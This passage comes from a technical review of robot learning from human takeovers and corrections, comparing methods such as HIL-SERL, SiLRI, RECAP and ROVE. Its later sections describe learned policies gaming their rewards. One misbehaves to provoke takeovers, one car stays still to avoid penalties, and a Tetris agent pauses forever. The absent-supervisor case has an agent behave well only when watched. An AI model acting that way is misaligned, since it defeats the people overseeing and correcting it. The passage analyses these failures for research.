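- 3: a critical state that requires immediate action
- 4: a crash that has already happened or that the person can't prevent

The model behind the scale assumes that people step in once the total cost of the last $w$ steps exceeds their tolerance, $\alpha$:

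$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

A stretch that ended in a takeover at grade 3 must have a cost above 3, and a quiet stretch under a tolerance of 2 must have a cost below 2, so the takeover stretch was worse. But a quiet stretch under a tolerance of 4 might have a cost of 3.5, so LfDI doesn't compare it with the takeover at grade 3. When a tolerant or distracted person doesn't step in, that is therefore weaker evidence that the robot did well, as MILE's formula also implies.

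LfDI fits a cost function to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, adding up the costs within each stretch. It also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the function to assign each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then copies the corrections and avoids high-cost actions everywhere else. Comparing many stretches lets the network learn which steps in a long stretch were bad, which is not possible with a fixed window before onset.

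People supervised cars in a simple traffic simulator. On a four-lane highway, the LfDI car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning. It also travelled almost twice as far as the HG-DAgger car. The advantage was smaller at a roundabout, where the LfDI car completed 72% of runs and the HG-DAgger car 61%. At a junction, the two completed about the same number of runs, but the LfDI car crashed less.

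The grades account for some of LfDI's performance. Before each run, Zhu and colleagues told the person roughly how tolerant to be. When they used that instruction as the label instead of the person's own grade, the crash rate on the highway rose to 58%. But LfDI also learned from extra unsupervised driving, in which every crash was automatically graded 4. Without that data, the crash rate was 50%. When the researchers left out the noise term and used the comparisons alone, it was 99%. The highway task also needed more than 2,200 takeovers, far more than anyone would want to provide on a real road.

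Zhu and colleagues suggest that people wait longer to step in as a robot improves, because they trust it to recover. Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner with the better robot. Both could be true if people come to trust a single robot over a long session but are more patient from the start with a robot that is visibly poor. However, neither study followed real people watching one robot improve.

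### When a machine decides

Watching a robot constantly is tiring, so some methods let software decide when to hand over control. In their logs, a takeover means that a score crossed a threshold, and a stretch without a takeover may only mean that nobody was watching. How much this matters depends on whether the training uses the timing of takeovers or only the corrections.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses only the corrections. Its software stores camera images and movements from the training episodes. Five times a second, it looks up moments that resemble the current view and checks whether the robot's proposed movements resemble the ones recorded then. After two poor matches in a row, it gives control to the operator. The policy keeps proposing movements while the operator steers, and after two good matches in a row, the software gives control back to the policy.

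Tang and Zhi compared automatic switching with an operator who switched control by hand, using the same training procedure on seven two-armed tasks such as folding a towel and packing a box. After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 30.9% to 80.0% with automatic switching and 68.6% with manual switching. Operators steered for 123 seconds per task with automatic switching and 180 with manual. Tang and Zhi attribute this to people keeping manual control after the robot has recovered, which fills the data with movements the policy already knows. Manual switching was slightly better on two of the seven tasks. The result is good evidence that software can choose useful moments for a demonstration, but the trigger detects unfamiliar behaviour, which isn't always wrong.

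*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, which learns from earlier corrections when the robot should ask for help. AIM reverses PVP's labels, giving the expert's action a value of −1 and the robot's action +1 if the two differ by more than a set amount. The +1 labels disappear as the robot's actions approach the expert's. TD learning spreads the labeled values to other states. The robot asks for help when its proposed action scores above a threshold, which AIM resets regularly so that the robot's actions exceed it in about 5% of recent states.

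In the MetaDrive simulator, AIM's car succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 62% for PVP and 61% for HG-DAgger. Each method was allowed 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. For PVP and HG-DAgger, this included every step the expert watched, but for AIM it included only the steps after the robot had asked for help. AIM therefore learned from about 1,900 expert actions and PVP from about 400. The comparison is fair if the expert's attention is the scarce resource, but it doesn't show that AIM picks better moments to ask for help.

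No people took part; the expert was a trained network. During the first two episodes, it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's. AIM learns almost the same rule. Cai and colleagues describe the trigger as an imitation of human judgement, but they tested it only against the network's rule.

Basing the reward on the timing of handovers is riskier when software triggers them. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, presents a framework (AGSA) that does this, giving the robot −1 for the last action before each handover, as RLIF does. To keep human judgement in the label, AGSA has the person rate whether each request for help was justified. The person then steers for a few steps and says whether this attempt went better than the previous one. These answers train the trigger, and the robot doesn't learn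 from the person's movements.

On a simulated two-legged walker, AGSA averaged a score of 117.6. When Xue and colleagues kept its −1 penalty but replaced its trigger with one that imitated the simulated operator's takeover decisions, the score fell to 6.2. The penalty's usefulness on the walker therefore depended on the trigger, but on a one-legged hopper the change made little difference (94.1 and 90.3). The simulated ratings came from value functions and the true reward, so they were more reliable than real people's would be.

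College students then supervised cars in MetaDrive, with random control delays to make the job harder. AGSA's cars succeeded in 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for PVP, and needed 7,900 steps of human involvement instead of 20,000. They also had more collisions and road departures per test drive than RLIF's cars (5.8 versus 3.9), perhaps partly because they drove further. Participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for RLIF.

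*UniIntervene* goes further and lets software make most of the corrections as well. A network estimates the value $V$ of the robot's situation, between 0 and 1, and a risk score adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\varepsilon$:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i \left[\varepsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\right]$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, $K$ is 5 and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9. If the value has been stuck at 0.4 for five steps, the risk is 0.049. If it has been rising by 0.02 per step, the risk is 0. Near the end of the task, when the value is stuck at 0.9 for five steps, the risk is only 0.008. A stuck value resembles the stalled progress that Teegavarapu and colleagues found before human takeovers. When the risk is high, the software finds a similar situation in a memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards a good state it reached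 afterwards, though a person can still override the software.

On five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the average success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL alone. Seven more successes in 100 trials could be partly luck. The drop in human control from 34.3% of steps to 14.6% is more convincing. A successor, *UniIntervene++*, trains the intervention software alongside the policy, so the timing of interventions adapts as the robot improves.

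In such a system, people take over mostly in the hardest cases, which neither the policy nor the recovery software could handle. A stretch without a takeover may mean that the person was waiting for the software to act. A rule fitted to ordinary takeovers, such as a two-second window or a fixed effort $c$, would need refitting.

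## Combining takeovers with task success on real robots

A guess about why the operator stepped in can be wrong, so several recent systems for real robots also record whether the robot completed the task. Takeovers are still useful because they provide evidence during the episode, while the success signal arrives only at the end. The systems differ most in whether they count a corrective action as good because a person chose it or judge it by its results.

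### How good corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the Q values of their reference policy to compare the person's action with the robot's at each correction. The person's action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures may slightly understate how often the person's action was better, because the reference policy can undervalue it when the person is pursuing a different solution that also works.

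Quality also varies within a task and between operators. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operators' movements were similar when they picked up the knot but varied widely where the task needed precision. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a practised operator needed 99 steps on average and an unpractised one needed 125.

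The problem is worse on humanoid robots. The operator in *ROVE* wears a headset and a motion-capture suit, and has to match the pose of a robot that is already close to failure. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back at first.

### Letting the outcome decide

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that rewards the robot when a classifier detects from camera images that the task is complete. Corrective actions get no special score. To train the classifier, an operator steers the robot for about five minutes and collects roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise while a person watches with a 3D mouse at hand.

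The software keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for practice. Takeover steps go into both, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. Suppose there are 2,000 demonstrated steps and 10,000 practice steps, 1,000 of them under human control. The first buffer then holds 3,000 steps and the second 10,000, so training uses each takeover step 4.3 times as often as each robot step.

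The critic learns a step's value from the task reward, so drawing that step more often doesn't raise its estimated value. In the peg episode, the person's three corrective steps and the final push give a return of 0.73 from step 6. If the person had needed six corrective steps instead of three, the return would have been 0.53. The policy can therefore learn to prefer the quicker correction, or a better movement that it finds by itself.

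The weakness is that a rescue can also make the preceding mistake look good, which is the problem PACT tries to correct. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates and make early training unstable. They found it worked better to give short, specific corrections and let the robot explore by itself the rest of the time.

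HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task its developers tried, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. The table shows some of these results, each from 100 trials. HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
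| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The gain in speed would be expected if the policy is trained to maximize reward rather than to match the operator. Discounting gives an earlier success a higher return, whereas training a policy to copy people does not favor moving faster than they do.

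To test whether the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. The extra demonstrations did not make up for the missing corrections on the precise tasks, where success fell to 48% for the memory module and 0% for the dashboard. Success stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a fast movement in which takeovers are impractical.

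This doesn't settle how to label the corrections. The closest evidence is a comparison with DAPG, a method that pulls the policy towards demonstrated actions, also given 200 demonstrations. DAPG did worse than HIL-SERL without corrections on the memory module (8% against 48%) and on flipping (72% against 100%), but better on the dashboard (18% against 0%). Pulling the robot towards human actions therefore hurt on the two tasks it could learn from the reward on its own, and helped a little on the dashboard task, which it could not.

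### Why other laboratories got lower scores

Other groups have had much less success with HIL-SERL. Zhao and colleagues found that it never learned to hang the knot, and that it pushed the T-shaped block into place in only 27% of trials. It also did much worse than OHP-RL and PACT on the harder tasks in tests run by those methods' developers.

Zhao and colleagues point to the size of the workspace. They moved objects by up to 30 cm in each direction and let the gripper rotate freely, while earlier experiments kept the movement under 10 cm. The robot takes longer to reach its first successes in a larger space, and until it does, the critic has little to learn from. They also trained for only 40 to 65 minutes per task. The original 100% scores therefore seem to depend on a confined workspace and enough training time, which are reasonable to expect at a factory station but not in a kitchen.

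The reward can also be wrong. A classifier that was 95% accurate on stored images made many errors once the robot began to produce new kinds of images. If it wrongly labeled 1% of images as successes, and the errors were independent, 63% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one false success. Zhao and colleagues had the operator correct such errors with a foot pedal, and retrained the classifier whenever new corrections arrived.

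### Trusting the operator where the operator is consistent

Zhao and colleagues built SiLRI to make better use of the corrections while the critic is still poor. They fit a separate network, $\beta$, to all the human actions. For each state, it gives the average human action $\mu_\beta(s)$ and the spread around it, $\sigma_\beta(s)$. The policy maximizes the task reward under the constraint

$$\lVert \mu_\pi(s) - \mu_\beta(s) \rVert \le \kappa\, \sigma_\beta(s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

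Here $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the policy's action and $\kappa$ is a constant. The policy has to stay close to people's actions where those are consistent, but it can follow the critic where they vary.

A third network enforces the constraint by learning a multiplier $\lambda(s) \ge 0$ for each state. The policy then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\left[-Q(s, \mu_\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\, \lVert \mu_\pi(s) - \mu_\beta(s) \rVert^2\right]$$

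A multiplier of 0 leaves only the critic term, a multiplier of 1 weights the critic and imitation terms equally, and a very large multiplier leaves almost pure imitation. The multiplier rises in states where the policy breaks the constraint and falls in other states. The software tests the constraint by comparing the squared distance with $6\sigma_\beta(s) + 0.1$.

Suppose the policy's movement differs from the average human movement by 0.6, a squared distance of 0.36. If the spread of human actions is 0.02, the limit is 0.22, and the multiplier rises because the squared distance exceeds it. A spread of 0.1 raises the limit to 0.7, so the multiplier falls towards 0. On a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier soon rose above 1 and later settled near 0.3, when imitation had 23% of the weight.

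Consistency is an imperfect stand-in for quality. If an operator makes the same mistake every time, the spread is small, and SiLRI would keep the robot close to that mistake. Mistaking inconsistency for poor quality is less harmful, because when people choose between two good solutions, the spread is large and SiLRI leaves the choice to the critic.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. They report that it reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes. On the cabinet task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes and HIL-SERL about 20 minutes longer. The table gives success rates after training, each from 15 trials. In the disturbed trials, the experimenters moved the object while the robot worked.

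| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | HG-DAgger, disturbed | HIL-SERL, disturbed | SiLRI, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | 7% | 33% | 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | 27% | 20% | 47% |
| Hanging a knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | 27% | 0% | 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | 27% | 27% | 80% |

HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate the operator, which works quickly, and it was the best method for the first ten minutes of training. But the robot also learns the operator's weaknesses. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate later dropped to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated in the data, while SiLRI reached a steady 100% after an hour.

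Experiments with altered versions of SiLRI fit this account. On the bin task, training without the imitation term reached similar performance about 13 minutes later. With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, performance rose quickly at first, then declined as poor corrections accumulated. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) similarly objects to methods that always imitate recorded actions, because a buffer that mixes human and robot data keeps pulling the policy in different directions even after it has improved.

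Zhao and colleagues also trained policies on the T-shaped block with the practised and the unpractised operator. SiLRI's success rate stayed at about 74% late in training. HG-DAgger's averaged 63% after an hour, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 40%. With one run per operator, this is only weak evidence that SiLRI copes better with differences in skill.

Zhao and colleagues' instructions to operators also affect how to interpret the log. The operator completes the first three to five episodes. After that, when the robot goes badly wrong, the operator lets it continue until time runs out. If the robot makes the same serious mistake twice in the same place, the operator steps in early in the next episode. After five failures in a row, the operator gives a complete demonstration. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody can follow these rules exactly, but the rules mean that operators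 deliberately leave some of the worst mistakes uncorrected. SiLRI can learn from such data because its reward comes from the task. Expert Intervention Learning treats uncorrected actions as good enough, so it would wrongly treat these mistakes as acceptable.

### A region instead of a target

Even a weak pull towards the operator's average action can hold the robot back once it has found a better one. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human actions to define a region within which the policy can follow the critic freely.

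A network learns a score $H(s,a)$ that is high near the actions people took in similar states. A second policy, trained on successful human data, supplies a reference action $a_{\text{ref}}$. The region contains every action that scores at least 90% as high as the reference:

$$H(s,a) \ge 0.9\, H(s, a_{\text{ref}})$$

Each human action contributes a bell curve of width $\sigma$ to the score. If people always do the same thing in a state, and the reference action matches it, the region extends $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/0.9)}$, or about $0.46\sigma$, in every direction. If their actions vary, the curves add up to a broader one, so the region grows and the robot gets more freedom, as in SiLRI.

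Outside the region, a formula replaces the critic's estimate. It always values an action below the reference action, and the value falls as the action gets further away. Training also keeps the critic from valuing the reference action too low in states from successful human data, and ranks up to ten robot actions before each takeover below the reference action. The operator marks states from which the robot can't recover, which gives the critic some of the failures that rescued episodes lack.

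The table gives success rates on five tasks with a real arm, from 60 trials of each final policy.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
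| Routing two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

Plain imitation beat both HIL-SERL and SiLRI on every task here, although their developers found the reverse. Each method does best when its designers test it, and the ranking of the others changes from one laboratory to the next. Experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest the same are safer to rely on.

In one such experiment, on the cable task, Luo and colleagues kept the region but added a penalty for departing from the reference action inside it. After about 70 minutes, success was 45% with the penalty and 90% without it. The reference policy, tested alone in a separate run, reached 65%. The difference between the versions with and without the penalty is large, but each was trained only once.

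Removing the region lowered success on four tasks, including by 18 points on the cables, but on the gear task it raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time taken. Luo and colleagues suggest that a task needing only small adjustments gains little from the restriction, especially when the corrections are inconsistent.

### Marking corrections as good in RECAP

The systems described so far train small networks for a single task. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a vision-language-action model with several billion parameters. Its method, RECAP, collects hundreds of episodes, retrains the model and repeats. The robot runs some episodes without help, and in others an expert can take over.

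People judge whether each episode succeeded, and the reward then counts time:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large. There is no discounting, so in a successful episode the return is minus the number of steps still to go. A value network $V$ learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. The advantage of an action compares the prediction with a later one:

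$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps now and 340 a second later. The robot has used 50 steps and come 60 steps closer, so the advantage is +10. If the later prediction is 380, the advantage is −30.

RECAP labels each action as improving or not, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's data qualifies as improving. The model receives the label as a short piece of text and learns to produce the recorded action given that text. When the robot works alone, the model always receives the "improving" label. Bad actions can therefore stay in the training data as examples of the other label, whereas Sirius would discard them.

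Corrective actions skip this test, and RECAP marks every one as improving, whatever the value network predicts. Amin and colleagues found this useful, and call it reasonable if experts always give good corrections. They also give reasons to doubt that assumption. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed. In their view, corrections serve to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not discover by itself, while its own practice refines the details.

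In the peg episode, lifting the peg at step 6 would be marked as improving even if the person first fumbled for a second. The robot's last actions before a takeover could be scored too highly if the person quickly repairs the damage, because their advantage depends on the state one second later.

On two long tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. The success rate exceeded 90% on every main task except varied laundry. One model made espresso for 13 hours, and another assembled boxes for use in a factory.

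No experiment removes only the corrections, so how much of this came from them is unknown. The closest evidence is from folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot learned only from its own attempts. Two rounds of 300 episodes raised successes per hour by 50%, so the method can work without takeovers. Operators could not have helped much there, since the robot was already nearly as fast as they were. Takeovers were common on the longer tasks. The espresso data contained 429 episodes with corrections and 414 without, and each round of box assembly had 360 with and 600 without.

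In another experiment, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without any takeover data, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, along with about 1,000 without. The result is therefore poor evidence that the reward alone was enough.

### Penalising the hesitation after a takeover

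*ROVE* adapts RECAP's approach to a humanoid robot with 50 controlled dimensions, where the assumption that corrections are good is hardest to defend. It divides an episode with a takeover into three stages. In the first, the robot acts alone. In the second, called adaptation, the operator has control but is still finding a workable pose. The third, recovery, begins when the operator starts to make steady progress.

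The reward places a penalty at $t_r$, the end of the adaptation stage:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -500 & \text{at the last step, if the robot failed alone} \\ -500 & \text{if } t = t_r \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the person in the peg episode hesitates at steps 6 and 7 and doesn't lift the peg until step 8. The table shows the undiscounted return from selected steps.

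| Return from step | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at the end of adaptation (step 7) | −508 | −503 | −502 | −501 | −1 |
| Penalty at onset (step 6) | −508 | −503 | −502 | −2 | −1 |

With the penalty at onset, the hesitation at step 7 looks almost as good as the recovery. Moving the penalty groups the hesitation with the failure instead. Placing the boundary slightly too late is the safer mistake because it only wastes a few good recovery steps.

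Both versions give step 0 a return of −508, although nothing was wrong with it. The value network makes up for this by leaning towards the better outcomes it has seen from similar states. Its target adds the rewards over the next 16 steps to the estimated value of the state reached:

$$\hat{V}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+15} r_i + V(s_{t+16})$$

Training then minimizes the optimistic loss

$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat{V}_t < V(s_t)\}\right| \left(\hat{V}_t - V(s_t)\right)^2$$

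The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the target is below the current estimate and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.7$, targets above the estimate have a weight of 0.7 and targets below it a weight of 0.3. Suppose half of the episodes that start like the peg episode succeed without help, with a return of −9, and the other half return −508. The estimate would settle at −258.5 with an ordinary squared loss, but settles at 0.7 × −9 + 0.3 × −508, or about −159, with the optimistic loss. The higher estimate makes the approach, which often leads to success, look more promising.

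The value network doesn't take actions as input, so it can also learn from videos of people. For each task, the researchers filmed 180 attempts by people using their own hands, half of them failures. The policy learns from marked actions, as in RECAP, but *ROVE* doesn't automatically mark corrections as improving. It marks an action as improving only if its advantage is in the top 30%, whether a person or the robot performed it.

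The robot started from about 220 demonstrations per task, then went through three rounds that each added roughly 70 to 100 episodes. Success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 9 of 20 trials (45.0%) to 16 of 20 (80.0%). Success at putting bread into a toaster rose from 17 of 30 trials (56.7%) to 26 of 30 (86.7%).

HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of takeover episodes, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations. Its robot often hesitated, as the operators had. Copying all the corrections made the robot perform worse, although the same data helped a method that could distinguish the stages.

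*ROVE* also had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that used the same robot data and reward labels. That version marked all corrections after the adaptation stage as improving, but it also trained its value network differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trusting the operator.

On the whiteboard task, with value targets that covered 50 steps instead of 16, success was 65% when the penalty came after adaptation and 50% when it came at onset. This fits the argument, but the difference is only three successes in 20 trials. Shortening the horizon to 16 steps had just as large an effect, raising success from 65% to 80%.

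## How a policy can satisfy the labels without doing the task well

Researchers use intervention labels to score what the person did, in the hope that a policy with good scores will also do the task well. But a policy can score well without doing the task well if it is corrected often, gives nobody a reason to correct it, or resembles the operator in ways that don't matter for the task. Researchers have seen some of these failures in experiments and have only derived others from the equations.

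### Being corrected pays

Suppose every step under human control earns a reward of +1 and every other step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that a person controls for a whole drive of 100 steps earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63$$

A car that drives flawlessly never needs help and earns 0. If the car has to misbehave for one step before the person reacts, it still earns 62.

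Peng and colleagues saw this failure in a preliminary experiment while designing PVP. The policy kept misbehaving to keep the person in control, and it learned nothing useful no matter how much help it got. They give no figures, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

Adding a reward for reaching the destination would not solve the problem. The person who takes over usually drives the car to its destination, so the policy would still get that reward after provoking many takeovers along the way.

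HACO has no +1 reward, but Li and colleagues saw something similar when they removed its takeover cost. In tests without a person, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. They conclude that it had learned to exploit the person's help. Another possible explanation is that the car had never experienced the consequences, because someone always took over near the edge during training. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

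PVP replaces the reward with a value label, so a longer takeover no longer earns more. In theory, the robot still has a smaller incentive to make mistakes and then correct them. In the peg episode, once the robot has learned to lift the peg off the rim, jamming it has a value of 0.9, while a clean insertion, which has no label, has a value of 0. If the critic fitted these targets exactly, a policy that jammed the peg and freed it would score higher than one that inserted it cleanly. PVP's 86% success rate in the driving simulator suggests that this incentive did not dominate there, perhaps because a neural network also spreads the labels to similar states.

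Teegavarapu and colleagues' two critics block the incentive more directly, because they keep the mistake that led to the takeover from getting credit for the bonus on corrective actions. However, clumsy corrections still get the bonus, and a mistake can still get credit through the task reward when the task succeeds after the rescue.

### Avoiding correction pays

Penalising takeovers can reward a robot for doing very little. Under RLIF's labels, a robot that finishes the task without help and one that waits harmlessly can both score 0, the highest possible return.

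Li and colleagues observed this in HACO. When they replaced the cosine cost with a constant cost of 1 per takeover, the trained car stayed at its starting point. The table compares the versions in tests without a person.

| Version of HACO | Success rate | Average task return | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine cost | 83% | 349 | 0.79 |
| Constant cost | 0% | 23 | 0.42 |
| No takeover cost | 0% | 85 | 1.07 |

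The car that didn't move had the fewest collisions, so it would have ranked first on safety alone. Li and colleagues suspect it stayed still because of badly timed takeovers, a problem the cosine cost is meant to reduce.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a similar case outside robotics, in which a program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

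A robot can score well by waiting only if the operator tolerates it. If the operator steps in only when there is danger, a takeover penalty gives the robot no reason to move. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often step in when progress stalls, and with such an operator the penalty also discourages idling. This may be why RLIF worked with an attentive expert on a real arm even though its labels don't directly measure task performance.

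The form of the penalty also matters. In their theory, Luo and colleagues give +1 for each step without a takeover, which is harmless if episodes never end but rewards delay if they end on success. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no takeovers, finishing in 5 steps would earn 4.5, and finishing in 20 steps would earn 12.8. RLIF's algorithm instead gives −1 for a takeover, which neither rewards nor penalizes delay.

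Errors that the operator can't see also don't lower the reward. If the gripper scratches the back of a part, out of view of the camera, the movement gets the same label as a careful one. If the movement that scratches the part is also faster, any reward for speed would favour it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a related problem called the absent supervisor. In one version, an agent loses 10 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, but loses nothing otherwise. An agent that can tell whether a supervisor is present can therefore avoid the shortcut when watched and take it at other times.

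*Parenting* (2019), a method for training agents from human feedback, deals with this by leaving unwatched actions out of the feedback instead of counting them as approved. After 50 queries to a supervisor, the agent took the best path in 96 of 100 trials with the supervisor absent. In the other four it ran into a wall because the scene looked unfamiliar without the supervisor. The same rule would help with takeover logs if the software recorded when the operator was watching, but it would not help with the scratched part, since the operator was watching and saw nothing wrong.

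### What reward-shaping theory allows

Many systems add a takeover penalty to a task reward instead of replacing it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such an addition is harmless. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Any policy that is best with these additions is also best without them. To see why, add them up over an episode of $T$ steps:

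$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the terms in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the robot did along the way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, shows that each Q value changes by the same amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

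The change doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some task. Such a change may be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires further assumptions about that task.

Klassen illustrates the danger with a simulated bicycle from 1998. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based reward would have cancelled the gain when the bicycle rode away. The +1 for human control has the same flaw, because the robot can earn it repeatedly without ever losing it.

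A takeover penalty has the opposite flaw, because it is never reversed. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, success earns a reward of 1 and a takeover earns -1. One policy succeeds in 5 steps, but a nervous operator takes over needlessly and the penalty falls on the second step. Another policy takes 20 steps to succeed, with no takeover. The slower policy gets the higher return.

| Policy | Task reward | Takeover penalty | Total |
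|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, one needless takeover | $0.95^4 = 0.81$ | −0.95 | −0.14 |
| 20 steps, no takeover | $0.95^{19} = 0.38$ | 0 | 0.38 |

The fast policy earns more task reward, but the slow one has the higher total. This result was calculated, not measured in an experiment, but it requires only one unnecessary takeover, and people do sometimes take over when they don't need to.

Here, any penalty below 0.46 would restore the right order. If the slower policy took 6 steps instead of 20, the penalty would have to be below 0.04. A small penalty can therefore reverse the order of two policies only when they are nearly equally good, so choosing the worse one does little harm. Res-HIL's penalties add up to less than 2% of the reward for success, which makes them much safer than a penalty as large as that reward.

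A takeover penalty can meet the theorem's condition. For example, the potential could be −1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. The robot then receives −0.95 when the person takes over, 0.05 for each further step under human control, and 1 when the person lets go. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly 0, so the penalty might speed up learning but couldn't change which policy is best.

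Real takeovers also fit the theorem poorly because the added reward must be a fixed function of the robot's states and actions, while a person may object to a movement at one time and accept it at another. The theorem does not apply to RLIF at all, because RLIF has no task reward whose best policy could be preserved.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics uses shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. In that study, potential-based rewards made learning only slightly faster, but the results depended less on the size of the rewards.

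### Safe interruptibility

Even without a penalty, takeovers can distort what a robot learns, because they change what happens after its actions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going out is therefore only about 0.5 per attempt, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

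Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot that learns the task as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such a robot has no reason to resist or provoke interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* likewise states that agents should "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

In their model, an interruption changes the robot's policy instead of the world around it. With probability $\theta I(s)$, the robot follows an interruption policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$, and otherwise it follows its own:

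$$\pi_{\text{mixed}}(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\, \pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) + \left(1 - \theta I(s)\right) \pi(a \mid s)$$

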